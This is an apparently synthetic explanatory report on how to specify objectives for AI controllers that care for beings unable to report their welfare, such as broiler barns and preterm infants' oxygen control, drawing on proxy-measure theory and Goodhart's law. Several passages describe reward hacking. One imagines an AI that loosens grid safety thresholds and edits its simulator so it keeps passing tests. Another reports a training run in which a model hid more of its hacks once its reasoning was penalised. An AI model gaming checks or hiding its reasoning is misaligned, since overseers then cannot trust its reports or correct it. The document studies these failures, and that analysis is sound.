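# Specifying objectives for AI systems that care for beings unable to report their welfare

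## Caring for those who cannot say how they are: inputs, outcomes and measures

An AI system that looks after living beings needs an objective, a statement of what counts as doing well that is precise enough for a computer to score. For example, a system that runs a barn of broilers (chickens raised for meat) might control the heating, fans and lights and decide when the birds get fresh litter. Its designer could reward it using input measures, which track what the birds receive, such as the depth of dry litter and the floor space per bird. Or the designer could use outcome measures, which track the birds' condition, such as how many have sore feet, how many limp and how many die.

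Input and outcome measures are both proxies, quantities that stand in for welfare because nobody can measure it directly. Either can improve while welfare declines. A barn can have deep litter and still hold sick chickens. It can also have very few lame chickens because somebody killed the lame ones the day before the count.

The same choice comes up in hospitals and nursing homes. A hen, a baby born at 26 weeks and a woman with advanced dementia are all unable to tell anyone reliably how they are.

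Farms already use machines to monitor animals. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported in *智慧养殖大有可为* (2026) that more than 150 patrol robots work on over 90 large chicken farms. The robots look for sick, weak and poorly laying hens and log the barn's temperature and humidity. China Daily's *AI tech modernizes pig farm operations* (2026) describes a robot on a pig farm in Jiangsu that records behaviour, water and feed intake, and signs of disease. FarmingUK's *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens* (2026) reports that British egg farms are testing software that analyses the flock's sounds for early signs of trouble.

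These systems mostly observe. Closed-loop control goes further: the machine measures a quantity and adjusts conditions by itself to keep that quantity in a set range. Amiri (2026), in *A Trans-Domain Digital Twin for Bio-Aware Control of Climate and Energy*, designed a controller of this type for a barn of 120 beef cattle, and has so far run it only in simulation. Every five minutes the controller draws up a short list of commands for the heaters, fans and dampers, predicts what each would do to the air in the barn, and picks the one with the lowest cost $J$:

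$$J = \alpha_c C_{\text{comfort}} + \alpha_e C_{\text{energy}} + \alpha_s C_{\text{safety}} + \alpha_f C_{\text{conflict}} - \beta_b B_{\text{bio}}$$

The four $C$ terms penalize thermal discomfort, energy use, safety risks and conflicting commands. $B_{\text{bio}}$ is "biological benefit", and the Greek letters are weights. The discomfort penalty is an input measure because it depends on the predicted climate. The biological benefit is a simulated outcome measure because it draws on a second model that estimates growth, feed efficiency and body heat. There is no separate term for pain or fear.

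### Why the silence matters for AI design

The usual ways of giving an AI system its goals rely on somebody who can object. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people mark a model's outputs as good or bad, and training pushes the model towards the kind they marked as good. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as still the foundation of efforts to give AI human values, whatever its faults. But a broiler chicken cannot complain about its care the way a person can complain about a chatbot's terrible advice.

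A more ambitious proposal leaves the machine uncertain about its own goal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) describe a game between a human and a robot in which only the human knows $\theta$, a parameter describing what the human wants. The robot's payoff is the human's reward, so the robot does best by working out $\theta$ from what the human does. Researchers now call these assistance games. In the best solutions, the human partly acts as a teacher. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) summarises the theory, the human picks actions that convey useful information, and the robot interprets them as picked for that purpose.

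If a hen takes the human's place, she has the information in one sense, since she feels whatever there is to feel. But she does not know that the machine is there to help her, and she does not scratch or squawk to teach it. If the farmer takes the human's place instead, the mathematics works again, but $\theta$ is now what the farmer wants, so the hen's welfare counts only as far as the farmer notices it and cares about it. A parent or another guardian may care much more about the one they look after, and learning from a guardian is one option for a combined objective.

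Approval is a flawed guide even with people who can speak. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (people come to want what they can get). A person who can speak can at least say that she has changed her mind, but with a being that cannot, a mistake in the objective remains until somebody thinks to measure something else.

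A compassionate AI controller would still have to find out which of its barns held suffering birds. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a language model on 3,000 synthetic documents meant to instil compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40% for instruction-tuning, the more usual approach. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated further training. Even if the effect could be made to last, the test measures how a model reasons, not whether it can detect suffering.

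### Structure, process and outcome

In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), the physician Avedis Donabedian set out medicine's standard scheme, which assesses care by its structure, process or outcome. Structure is the setting of care, including buildings, equipment and staff qualifications. Process is what the staff do, such as taking a history, ordering tests and choosing treatment. Outcome is what happens to the patient, in terms of recovery, restored function and survival. In a nursing home, the number of nurses on a shift is structure, a prescription for a sedative is process, and a resident's fall is an outcome.

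Structure and process both describe what somebody provides or does, so both count as inputs from here on.

Animal scientists arrived at nearly the same division. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in its *Statement on the use of animal-based measures* (2012), separated resource-based measures, such as space and bedding, from management-based measures, such as how often a farmer milks the cows or whether an animal gets an anaesthetic before a mutilation. It treated both as inputs, and animal-based measures, which record an animal's response or an effect on it, as outcomes. Animal-based measures can be taken directly from the animal, as with a wound or a limp, or from records such as growth and water consumption. An outcome measure in this sense need not be anything the animal would care about. For example, EFSA counts feed conversion, the ratio of feed eaten to weight gained, as an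 animal-based measure, though it also affects how much the farmer spends on feed.

Means and ends are hard to separate. Donabedian preferred to think of a chain in which each intermediate end is the means to a further one. For example, a nurse turns up the oxygen in an incubator, the baby's blood oxygen rises, and this affects whether the baby survives with healthy eyes and lungs. The blood oxygen level is an intermediate outcome. It is a state of the baby's body, as a final outcome would be, but its importance depends on what it leads to. Donabedian classed such readings with process for roughly this reason, since they need the same sort of validation.

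### The case for inputs and the case for outcomes

Inputs are easy to specify and check. An inspector can measure how much floor each bird has with a tape measure. EFSA notes that inputs are often easier to record than an animal's responses and steadier over time, and that a few have such well-documented effects that they can replace the outcome. It gives the example of water, since animals that have it are rarely thirsty. Inputs are also under somebody's control, so a machine that finds wet litter has identified what to change.

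An input gives an animal only an opportunity. The animal may be unable to use it, or may not get its share. The review *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare* describes barns in which heat spreads unevenly, so that chickens in the colder parts crowd together for warmth. A controller judged by average temperature could get a perfect score in such a barn. Dairy researchers had a similar problem with cubicles, the stalls where cows rest. Assessors used to measure a cubicle's size and softness. *The Use of the General Animal-Based Measures Codified Terms* (Brscic, Contiero and colleagues, 2021) recounts how researchers came to prefer timing how long a cow takes to lie down. If a cow hesitates and shuffles before lying down, that is evidence about the cubicle that measuring its size and softness would not provide.

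Outcomes are attractive because they reflect the combined effects of all the inputs, including those nobody thought to list. Donabedian called them "the ultimate validators" of care, but he also gave several reasons to be careful with them, which apply rather well to machines.

Things other than care affect outcomes. A flock's sore feet may come from damp litter, but also from the feed or the breed, and a system that learns from its score will be rewarded for a healthy batch of chicks and penalised for a poor one, however well it cared for them. Some outcomes come too late to guide care. Donabedian mentions effects that take decades to appear, and a machine that adjusts a baby's oxygen today cannot wait until the child starts school to find out whether it did well. A bad outcome also does not identify its cause. In one of EFSA's examples, a lame cow loses out at the feed trough, which raises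 her risk of metabolic disease, and lies down for longer, which raises her risk of udder infection if the stall is dirty. A system that detected only the infection would still have to trace it back to her lameness.

Outcomes are harder to measure, too. Death is easy. Pain varies over hours and months, and an inspector who visits once sees only how bad it is on the day. EFSA cites a proposal by the biologist Donald Broom to plot the intensity $I$ of a problem against time $t$ and take the area under the curve,

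$$\text{magnitude} = \int I(t)\,dt,$$

so that a mild limp lasting all winter can outweigh a sharp injury that heals in a week. Getting that curve takes repeated measurement of the same animal. Automatic recording could make this cheap, which is one of the better arguments for putting cameras in barns.

*Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* (1979) describes a similar, growing controversy among doctors over process and outcome. It quotes a dissenter, Morehead, who thought that too much emphasis on outcomes would harm efforts to improve ordinary medical practice.

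EFSA recommended that farms use input measures to reduce the risk of poor welfare and animal-based measures, which it considers the most appropriate indicators, to find out how the animals are doing. This seems sensible, but there are two reasons not to copy it directly into an AI's objective. First, EFSA was advising people who assess farms, and their scores do not usually control conditions in the barn from minute to minute. What happens when a machine maximises a proxy is a separate problem with its own formal theory. Second, setting a minimum for litter or space requires knowing how strongly particular inputs are linked to particular outcomes, and EFSA acknowledged that in many cases this was unknown.

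### Three views of what welfare is

So far this report has used the word "welfare" without defining it. In *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools*, Van der Staay, Goerlich and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly 60 years of research have not produced a common understanding of the term, and complain that people often build assessment tools without stating which definition they are using.

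Most of the disagreement about animal welfare is among three views, which Fraser (2003) described in *Assessing Animal Welfare at the Farm and Group Level*. The first is that an animal fares well if its body works well, meaning that it is healthy, grows and reproduces. The second is that welfare depends on how the animal feels, so pain and fear are bad and contentment is good. The third is that an animal should live a reasonably natural life and do the things its kind does.

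These views overlap a great deal, since sick animals usually feel awful. But they can lead to different conclusions, as in a case Fraser describes. Many farms keep pregnant sows in stalls so narrow that they cannot walk or turn round. In 1997 a scientific committee of the European Union reviewed the research and found serious welfare problems in even the best stalls. In 2001 Australian scientists reviewed much the same research and concluded that stalls could meet the animals' needs. The EU adopted a ban, while the American pig industry used the Australian review to argue that a ban had no scientific basis.

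Both groups were careful, but they judged welfare differently. The Australians used growth, reproduction, injury and health, so walking mattered to them only if sows that walked turned out healthier. On these measures, sows in stalls did about as well as sows in groups. The Europeans also counted signs of frustration, and they treated being able to root and explore as good in itself. Fraser attributes the opposite verdicts, at least partly, to this difference in values.

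An AI's objective reflects a position in this dispute, whether or not its designer knows about it. The biological term in Amiri's cost function is based largely on growth and feed efficiency, which belong to the first view. In a sow barn, a term like that would favour letting a sow turn round only if turning round made her grow better. Precise sensors do not solve this problem. Fraser points out that scientists can score a variable with complete objectivity and still have chosen it because of their values.

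For human beings the third view needs a different wording, because people have convictions about how to live. On this version, a life goes well when it is in line with the person's own values. A lifelong vegetarian who now has dementia might happily eat the sausages on her plate. She is well nourished and enjoying herself, so on the first two views there is no problem. On the third there may be a serious one, and it can't be detected from her facial expression. Even apart from values, the same bodily result can suit one way of life and ruin another. Donabedian cites a treatment that fixes a dislocated hip in one position. Doctors considered it good medicine for white patients, but it could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or in the saddle.

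Welfare is not simply whatever the designer prefers. Fraser imagines a boy who catches a frog, supposes that it must be cold and tired of eating flies, and puts it in his warm, dry bed with some peppermints. The boy means well but endangers the frog. Frogs have interests that do not depend on anybody's opinion, and evidence can show what many of them are.

### Validity and reliability

Once a designer has decided which outcome counts, the remaining question is whether a given measure tracks it. Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks the thing it is meant to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different assessors, give the same result. (EFSA uses "repeatability" for one assessor measuring twice and keeps "reliability" for agreement between assessors; here the one word covers both.)

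A measure can be reliable and still have very little validity. Two robots may agree on how many eggs a flock laid, but the count may be almost no evidence of whether the hens are afraid. A more familiar problem is a valid measure that is unreliable. Two inspectors may watch the same cow and disagree about whether she limps, so EFSA wants assessors to retrain regularly against a common standard. EFSA also asks that a measure stay the same when only irrelevant things change, such as weather that does not affect the animal's welfare. A measure that is valid at one stage of an animal's life may be useless at another.

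Reliability is easy to test, since one can simply measure again. Validity is harder. EFSA recommends comparing the measure with an independent assessment of the same welfare outcome. For adults in pain, researchers can ask them. For a being that cannot answer, the independent assessment is itself a proxy, and researchers have to build a case from several kinds of indirect evidence:

- They can score known groups, such as animals with and without a fresh wound, and see whether the measure tells the groups apart.
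- They can give a painkiller, since a true pain score ought to fall after an effective drug and stay roughly where it was after a dummy dose.
- They can compare the score with physiology, such as heart rate or stress hormones, which should move with it if both reflect distress.
- They can let the being choose, and see what it approaches, what it avoids and how hard it will work for something.

Each measure can mislead. Some painkillers also make a patient drowsy, and a drowsy patient grimaces less whether or not the pain has gone. Heart rate rises with excitement as well as fear. Observing a being's choices comes closest to asking it directly, and Fraser regards preference research as a way to learn an individual animal's priorities. But it cannot determine what to do when animals in the same barn have conflicting interests, as when most sows benefit from living in a group but a few get badly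 bullied.

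## How maximising a measure can lower the welfare it stands for

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised this, saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts this history and applies the idea, now known as Goodhart's law, to the tests that developers use to score AI models.

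Under Goodhart's law, a measure that correlates with welfare may stop doing so when a system maximises it. Suppose that, across a thousand ordinary farms, flocks with healthier feet also fare better overall. None of those farmers was trying to get the best possible foot score regardless of everything else, so a machine that maximises the score may do things that none of them did. In the notation of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), if $M$ is the measure and $V$ is what the designer cares about, the policy with the highest expected $M$ need not have the highest expected $V$, even if the two correlate in past data. Past records therefore can't fully validate a proxy. Someone also has to test it with a system that is maximising it.

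A saying gives no idea of when the damage starts or how bad it gets. For that one needs a model.

### A model with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, in which a person's utility $U(s)$ increases with each attribute. Resources are limited by a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with each attribute. Once resources run out, nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute $s_i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$.

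A robot acts on this world, but its reward depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The robot increases its reward step by step for as long as it can.

The first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

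This does not yet prove harm, because the lowest possible value might be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee harm. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad (formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact for every $u$). The second is that some missing attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, for any level of utility, some value of $b_k$ is low enough to guarantee that the robot ends up below that level.

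Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The first condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that utility and resource costs each add up attribute by attribute and that no attribute becomes almost free.

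Diminishing returns also explain why optimisation often helps before it harms. The rewarded attributes may at first be the ones that most need improving. As they improve, each further gain adds less utility, while each further cut to the unrewarded attributes removes more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation website with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two they put in the reward, total utility eventually fell below its starting level.

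### A barn with ten units of effort

The same thing can happen in a barn with just two attributes. A controller has ten units of effort, such as hours of labour, to split between the birds' foot health, $m$, and their freedom of movement, $u$. Each unit spent on an attribute raises it by one. The birds' welfare is

$$W = \sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u},$$

where the square roots give diminishing returns. The barn has a camera that inspects feet and nothing that detects freedom of movement, so the controller's reward is $\sqrt{m}$ alone.

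| State $(m, u)$ | Effort in use | Reward $\sqrt{m}$ | Welfare $\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the start | 4 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| (8, 2) | 10 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| (10, 0), the highest reward | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (5, 5), the highest welfare | 10 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

At the start, six units of effort are idle. The controller puts them all into foot health, and welfare rises from 2.83 to 4.24. After that, the only way to raise the reward further is to take effort away from freedom of movement. Moving the last two units raises foot health by 0.33 but lowers freedom of movement by 1.41, so welfare drops to 3.16.

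The reward rises the whole way, so a farmer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Starting the barn at the best split, (5, 5), would not help either. The controller would leave it immediately, because (5, 5) has a lower reward than (8, 2).

The birds do end up slightly better off than they began, because freedom of movement can't go below zero and, in this formula, losing all of it lowers welfare by only a limited amount. If welfare were $\log m + \log u$ instead, it would fall without limit as $u$ approached zero. Which formula is closer to the truth depends on whether healthy feet can make up for being unable to move at all, which the camera can't show.

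### Weaker incentives

Economists reached a related result thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss an American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and that a fixed wage would be better.

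In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, and who puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate of pay for measured performance is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2 \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and $B_2$ is the same for the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ is how much more tiring further effort on one task becomes when the worker puts more effort into the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it.

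Suppose both values are 1. If the tasks don't interfere with each other, $C_{12}$ is zero and the employer should pay the full value of measured work. If $C_{12}$ is half of $C_{22}$, the best rate is 0.5. If effort on one task simply replaces effort on the other, $C_{12}$ equals $C_{22}$ and the best rate is zero, so the employer should pay a fixed wage. Critics of tying teachers' pay to test scores could therefore be right even if the tests were perfectly accurate.

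In an extreme case, a homeowner hires a builder to renovate a house and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a share of measured performance, the best one then includes no bonus for punctuality.

It is hard to give an AI system the equivalent of a fixed wage. A fixed wage works in the model because people don't mind working up to a point and, when they are indifferent about how to divide their effort, will divide it as the employer prefers. But if a controller were trained only on its reward, and that reward did not depend on anything in the barn, training would not teach it to turn on the fans.

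Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI and include something like goodwill. In their version a number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, describes how far the system's behaviour follows its evaluation. The remainder, $1 - \lambda$, follows what the designer really wanted, which the system has picked up in some other way. Applied to the barn, with a weight of 1 on each attribute, the controller behaves as though it were maximising

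$$\sqrt{m} + (1 - \lambda)\sqrt{u}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ it splits the ten units into (8, 2). The split approaches (10, 0) as $\lambda$ approaches 1, and the ideal (5, 5) as $\lambda$ approaches 0.

Wang and Huang prove that for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, the unmeasured attributes get no more effort than they should, and usually less, and the overall result falls short of the best possible. They conclude that reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting gaps in the evaluation, is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The proof needs only mild assumptions, but it shows only that the system falls short of an ideal one, and the shortfall can be small. At (8, 2), the barn is only 5% short of the best welfare available. Even an inevitable distortion can vary a great deal in size. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*,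 reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

When an AI system runs a whole farm, the tools it controls can go wrong individually or in pairs, as when the heating and ventilation work against each other. A barn with ten devices has 45 pairs. Wang and Huang show that if a constant share of pairs interact, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that anyone checks falls towards zero as tools are added.

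### How much a safe objective would have to contain

One response is to write a longer objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how long it would have to be. They study objectives that score only what happens, and they call these consequentialist. The alternative is to score the system's actions directly, for example by how closely it imitates a skilled stockperson. (This is not the same distinction as the one between outcome and input measures. A reward for the depth of litter in the barn is consequentialist in their sense, though litter depth is an input measure.)

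One definition of catastrophe starts from two agents that don't know what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about the world, so it is useless but fairly harmless. For example, a robot with random settings falls over and lies there. The second is highly capable and does much more harm, because it rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal unrelated to what anyone wanted. A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies somewhere between the performance of these two agents.

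Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information that a safe objective must contain:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)} \; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

The left side is the number of bits about the true goal $r^*$ that the written objective $\hat r$ contains. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$. When that chance is small, the designer needs a long list of acceptable outcomes, because most of them will be impossible. The other factor measures how far the safety threshold lies above $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, where $\bar V$ is the average result of pursuing the best arbitrary goal and $\bar\sigma$ is its standard deviation. This factor grows as good results become rarer.

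The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises perfectly, that the designer fixes the objective in advance, and that whether an outcome is possible is unrelated to whether it is good. It also assumes that the value of one outcome is no evidence about the value of any other. This assumption is false in a barn, where birds that do well on eight centimetres of dry litter will probably do well on nine. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups.

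Marklund and colleagues suggest that the minimum could be very large, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula can also give a small minimum. With the threshold at 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ at 0.01 and the chance of attaining any outcome at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph. The minimum reaches the larger figures only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare among those the agent could bring about. This is plausible for a superintelligent system that can act on the whole world, but much less so for a controller that can only adjust fans and heaters.

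### When the measure is wrong

So far the controller's measure has been accurate as far as it went. The camera reported the true state of the birds' feet. Another group of models drops that assumption and writes the measure as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. Choosing the option with the highest $M$ tends to select for both a high $G$ and a large error in the right direction.

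El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of maximising a measure depends on how often very large errors occur in it. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. If a company ranks 10,000 barns by how few foot lesions their cameras detect, and every camera makes only small mistakes, the top barns will have healthy birds. But if one camera in a thousand has slipped and is filming a wall, ten barns will show no lesions at all, and a company that copies the practices of its top ten may be copying barns that ranked highest only because their cameras had slipped. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a gradual decline in which optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as large errors become more common compared with large differences in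 the goal.

Those results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that the strong form can then appear even when very large errors are rare. Errors in measuring animals' welfare often do depend on that welfare. A sick chicken may sit in a corner where the camera can't see her, so the camera's errors are largest for the birds in the worst condition. The paper also identifies a benign case, in which the correlation between $M$ and $G$ disappears at high scores while $G$ continues to rise. A vanishing correlation is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone is worse off.

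### Three routes to a better score

A score can improve without any improvement in welfare because the system shifts effort, alters the measurement or alters the being.

The ten-unit barn is an example of shifting effort. The foot score is accurate, but the birds lost something nobody measured to achieve it. Their feet are fine, so someone has to measure something else to find the problem.

Altering the measurement changes the record but not the being's welfare. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. Nursing home staff can give a resident a false diagnosis that removes the resident from a drug statistic. Killing lame chickens before an inspection also alters the measurement, because it changes which birds get counted. Marklund and colleagues imagine an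 AI system that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and the equipment shuts itself down, so the AI system loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that it continues to pass the tests.

AI training has already produced a milder case. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs of reward hacking. In one small Google training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, so a developer who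 judged the model only by its words would have concluded that it was hacking less. But features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without this penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to stop. It is weaker evidence that the penalty affected the amount of hacking, which might have increased anyway as the model found more shortcuts.

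Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, systems move from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself, though they offer only a partial formal analysis. In principle, a fairly simple practical defence against an altered measurement is to have someone independent measure the same thing again with equipment the system can't tamper with.

That defence fails if the system has altered the being. For example, cutting the tips off hens' beaks can protect the flock's feathers without removing whatever made the birds peck each other. An honest inspector will correctly report that the feathers are in better condition.

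A caring system must be allowed to change the being it cares for, since treating a wound does that, but whether a change is acceptable depends on how it improves the score. A painkiller and a drug that paralyses the face can both stop a patient from grimacing. The painkiller reduces the pain, while the paralysing drug only stops the face from showing it. Telling them apart requires a sign of pain that doesn't depend on facial muscles, or a patient who can say that it still hurts.

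The formal models cover these routes unevenly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot measures its rewarded attributes correctly, so their theorems are about shifted effort. The equation $M = G + \xi$ allows for false readings, whether or not anyone caused them. Altering the being doesn't fit either model very neatly. A designer could add an intact beak to the list of attributes, but would have to think of it first.

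### Why a silent being removes the usual correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, and both would work in the ten-unit barn if somebody could see everything that matters to the birds.

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute missing from its reward. The controller would then have to keep freedom of movement at 2, so it would put its idle effort into foot health and stop at (8, 2), where welfare is 4.24.

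The other is to let a person inspect the world at regular intervals and then leave the reward alone, replace it or switch the robot off. At (8, 2), a little more freedom of movement is worth twice as much as a little more foot health. A person who knew this would start rewarding freedom of movement, then stop the controller at (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such repeated corrections guarantee improvement if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react and doesn't waste resources. Without the second condition, the robot might destroy a lot of something valuable for a tiny gain in its reward, and the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once.

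With most products, designers learn what their measures miss because users complain, cancel their subscriptions or sue. The designers of a website will probably hear if its community's well-being collapses, even if they never measured it.

Hens can't report their welfare, so the farmer sees only foot health rising from 2 to 8 to 10 and can't tell from those numbers that it was time to intervene at 8. The first remedy also fails, because a controller can't hold freedom of movement at 2 if nothing in the barn measures it.

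Marklund and colleagues also favour updating the objective as the system runs. The designer could give feedback on what the system does, the system could ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of, or it could learn the designer's wishes directly from the environment. In all three cases, as in an assistance game with the farmer, the system learns what the designer wants but not how well the hen is doing.

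Beings that cannot report their welfare can still show signs of harm. A bird with no room to move may eventually weaken or die, and somebody will notice. But by then most of the harm has happened, and if corrections are made only when conditions are dreadful, a lot of ordinary misery will continue.

### Where the theory does not apply

Not every proxy becomes harmful. In the barn, raising $m$ from 2 to 6 would be purely beneficial, because the effort would otherwise have been wasted. A neglected farm or an understaffed ward may have room for many such improvements, and a crude measure may be good enough to find them.

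Weak optimisation is also safer. Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that some objective, optimised to some limited degree, does better than an uninformed agent, however little the designer conveys about the true goal. The theorem requires that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a system close to its original behaviour or by stopping its training early. The theorem shows that a suitable degree of optimisation exists but not how to find it, and stopping early gives up some of the benefit.

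Weak optimisation at each step can also add up to strong optimisation over a year. The cattle-barn controller that Amiri designed picks from a short list of commands every five minutes, so it would make about 105,000 choices a year. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot also moves in small steps, and their theorems are about where it ends up.

The other main exception is for attributes that are closely linked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem relies on the robot always being able to trade some of a missing attribute for some of a rewarded one. Suppose instead that healthier feet make walking easier, so that each unit of effort spent on foot health also adds half a unit of freedom of movement. Welfare is then

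$$W = \sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u + m/2},$$

where $u$ is now the effort spent directly on freedom of movement. The split (5, 5) gives 4.97, (8, 2) gives 5.28 and (10, 0) gives 5.40. The controller that cares only about feet now finds the best allocation there is. With these formulas, that remains true whenever a unit of effort on foot health adds more than about 0.38 units of freedom of movement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula points the same way. If work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best incentive is stronger than it would otherwise be.

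The link between foot health and walking has to hold for whatever the controller does, and past data may not show whether it will. The birds will probably walk more if the controller improves their feet by keeping the litter dry. But confining them to small mesh platforms above the damp litter may improve their feet just as much, while they hardly walk at all.

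## Automatic oxygen control for preterm infants

Some intensive care units for newborns already use closed-loop control, in which a machine adjusts the baby's oxygen supply, and researchers have compared it with ordinary care in a trial of more than a thousand babies. Babies born before 28 weeks of pregnancy have immature lungs, and the vast majority need extra oxygen, often for weeks. The machine's objective is to keep the level of oxygen in the baby's blood, an intermediate outcome, within a range that doctors have chosen. It does this better than busy nurses can, but the babies have not clearly fared better as a result.

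### How the loop works

A pulse oximeter shines red light through the baby's skin and measures how much the blood absorbs. *The Utility of Umbilical Cord Pulse Oximetry* explains that the device uses this measurement to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Doctors set a target range, such as 91–95%.

A computer in the ventilator compares the readings with the range and adjusts the fraction of oxygen in the gas that the baby breathes. Air is 21% oxygen, and the machine can go up to 100%. If the saturation falls to 84%, the machine adds oxygen, takes another reading and adjusts again. The richer gas takes time to reach the baby, and the oximeter takes time to register the change, so an algorithm that reacts too strongly will give too much oxygen.

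Kaltsogianni, Dassios and Greenough (2025), in *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support*, list several designs. Some algorithms follow fixed rules. Others are proportional-integral-derivative controllers, a standard type in engineering, which in their basic form change the oxygen fraction by

$$\Delta F(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d \frac{de(t)}{dt},$$

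where $e(t)$ is how far the saturation is below its target. The $K_p$ term responds to the present shortfall, the $K_i$ term to a shortfall that persists, and the $K_d$ term to how fast the shortfall is changing. Nothing in the formula refers to the baby's eyes, lungs or chance of survival.

Without automatic control, nurses adjust the oxygen by hand, which is a lot of work because preterm babies breathe irregularly. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* cites studies in which staff kept oxygen saturation in the target range only 16–64% of the time, and attributes this partly to staffing levels and alarm fatigue.

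### Why the level matters

Too much oxygen damages a preterm baby's lungs and raises the risk of retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the blood vessels in the retina that can cause blindness. Too little can kill the baby and may harm the bowel and brain.

*Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Carlo, Finer et al., 2010) recounts that trials in the 1950s linked unrestricted oxygen to retinopathy. Doctors responded in the 1960s by limiting the oxygen fraction to 50%. Researchers later estimated that the limit caused 16 extra deaths for each case of blindness it prevented.

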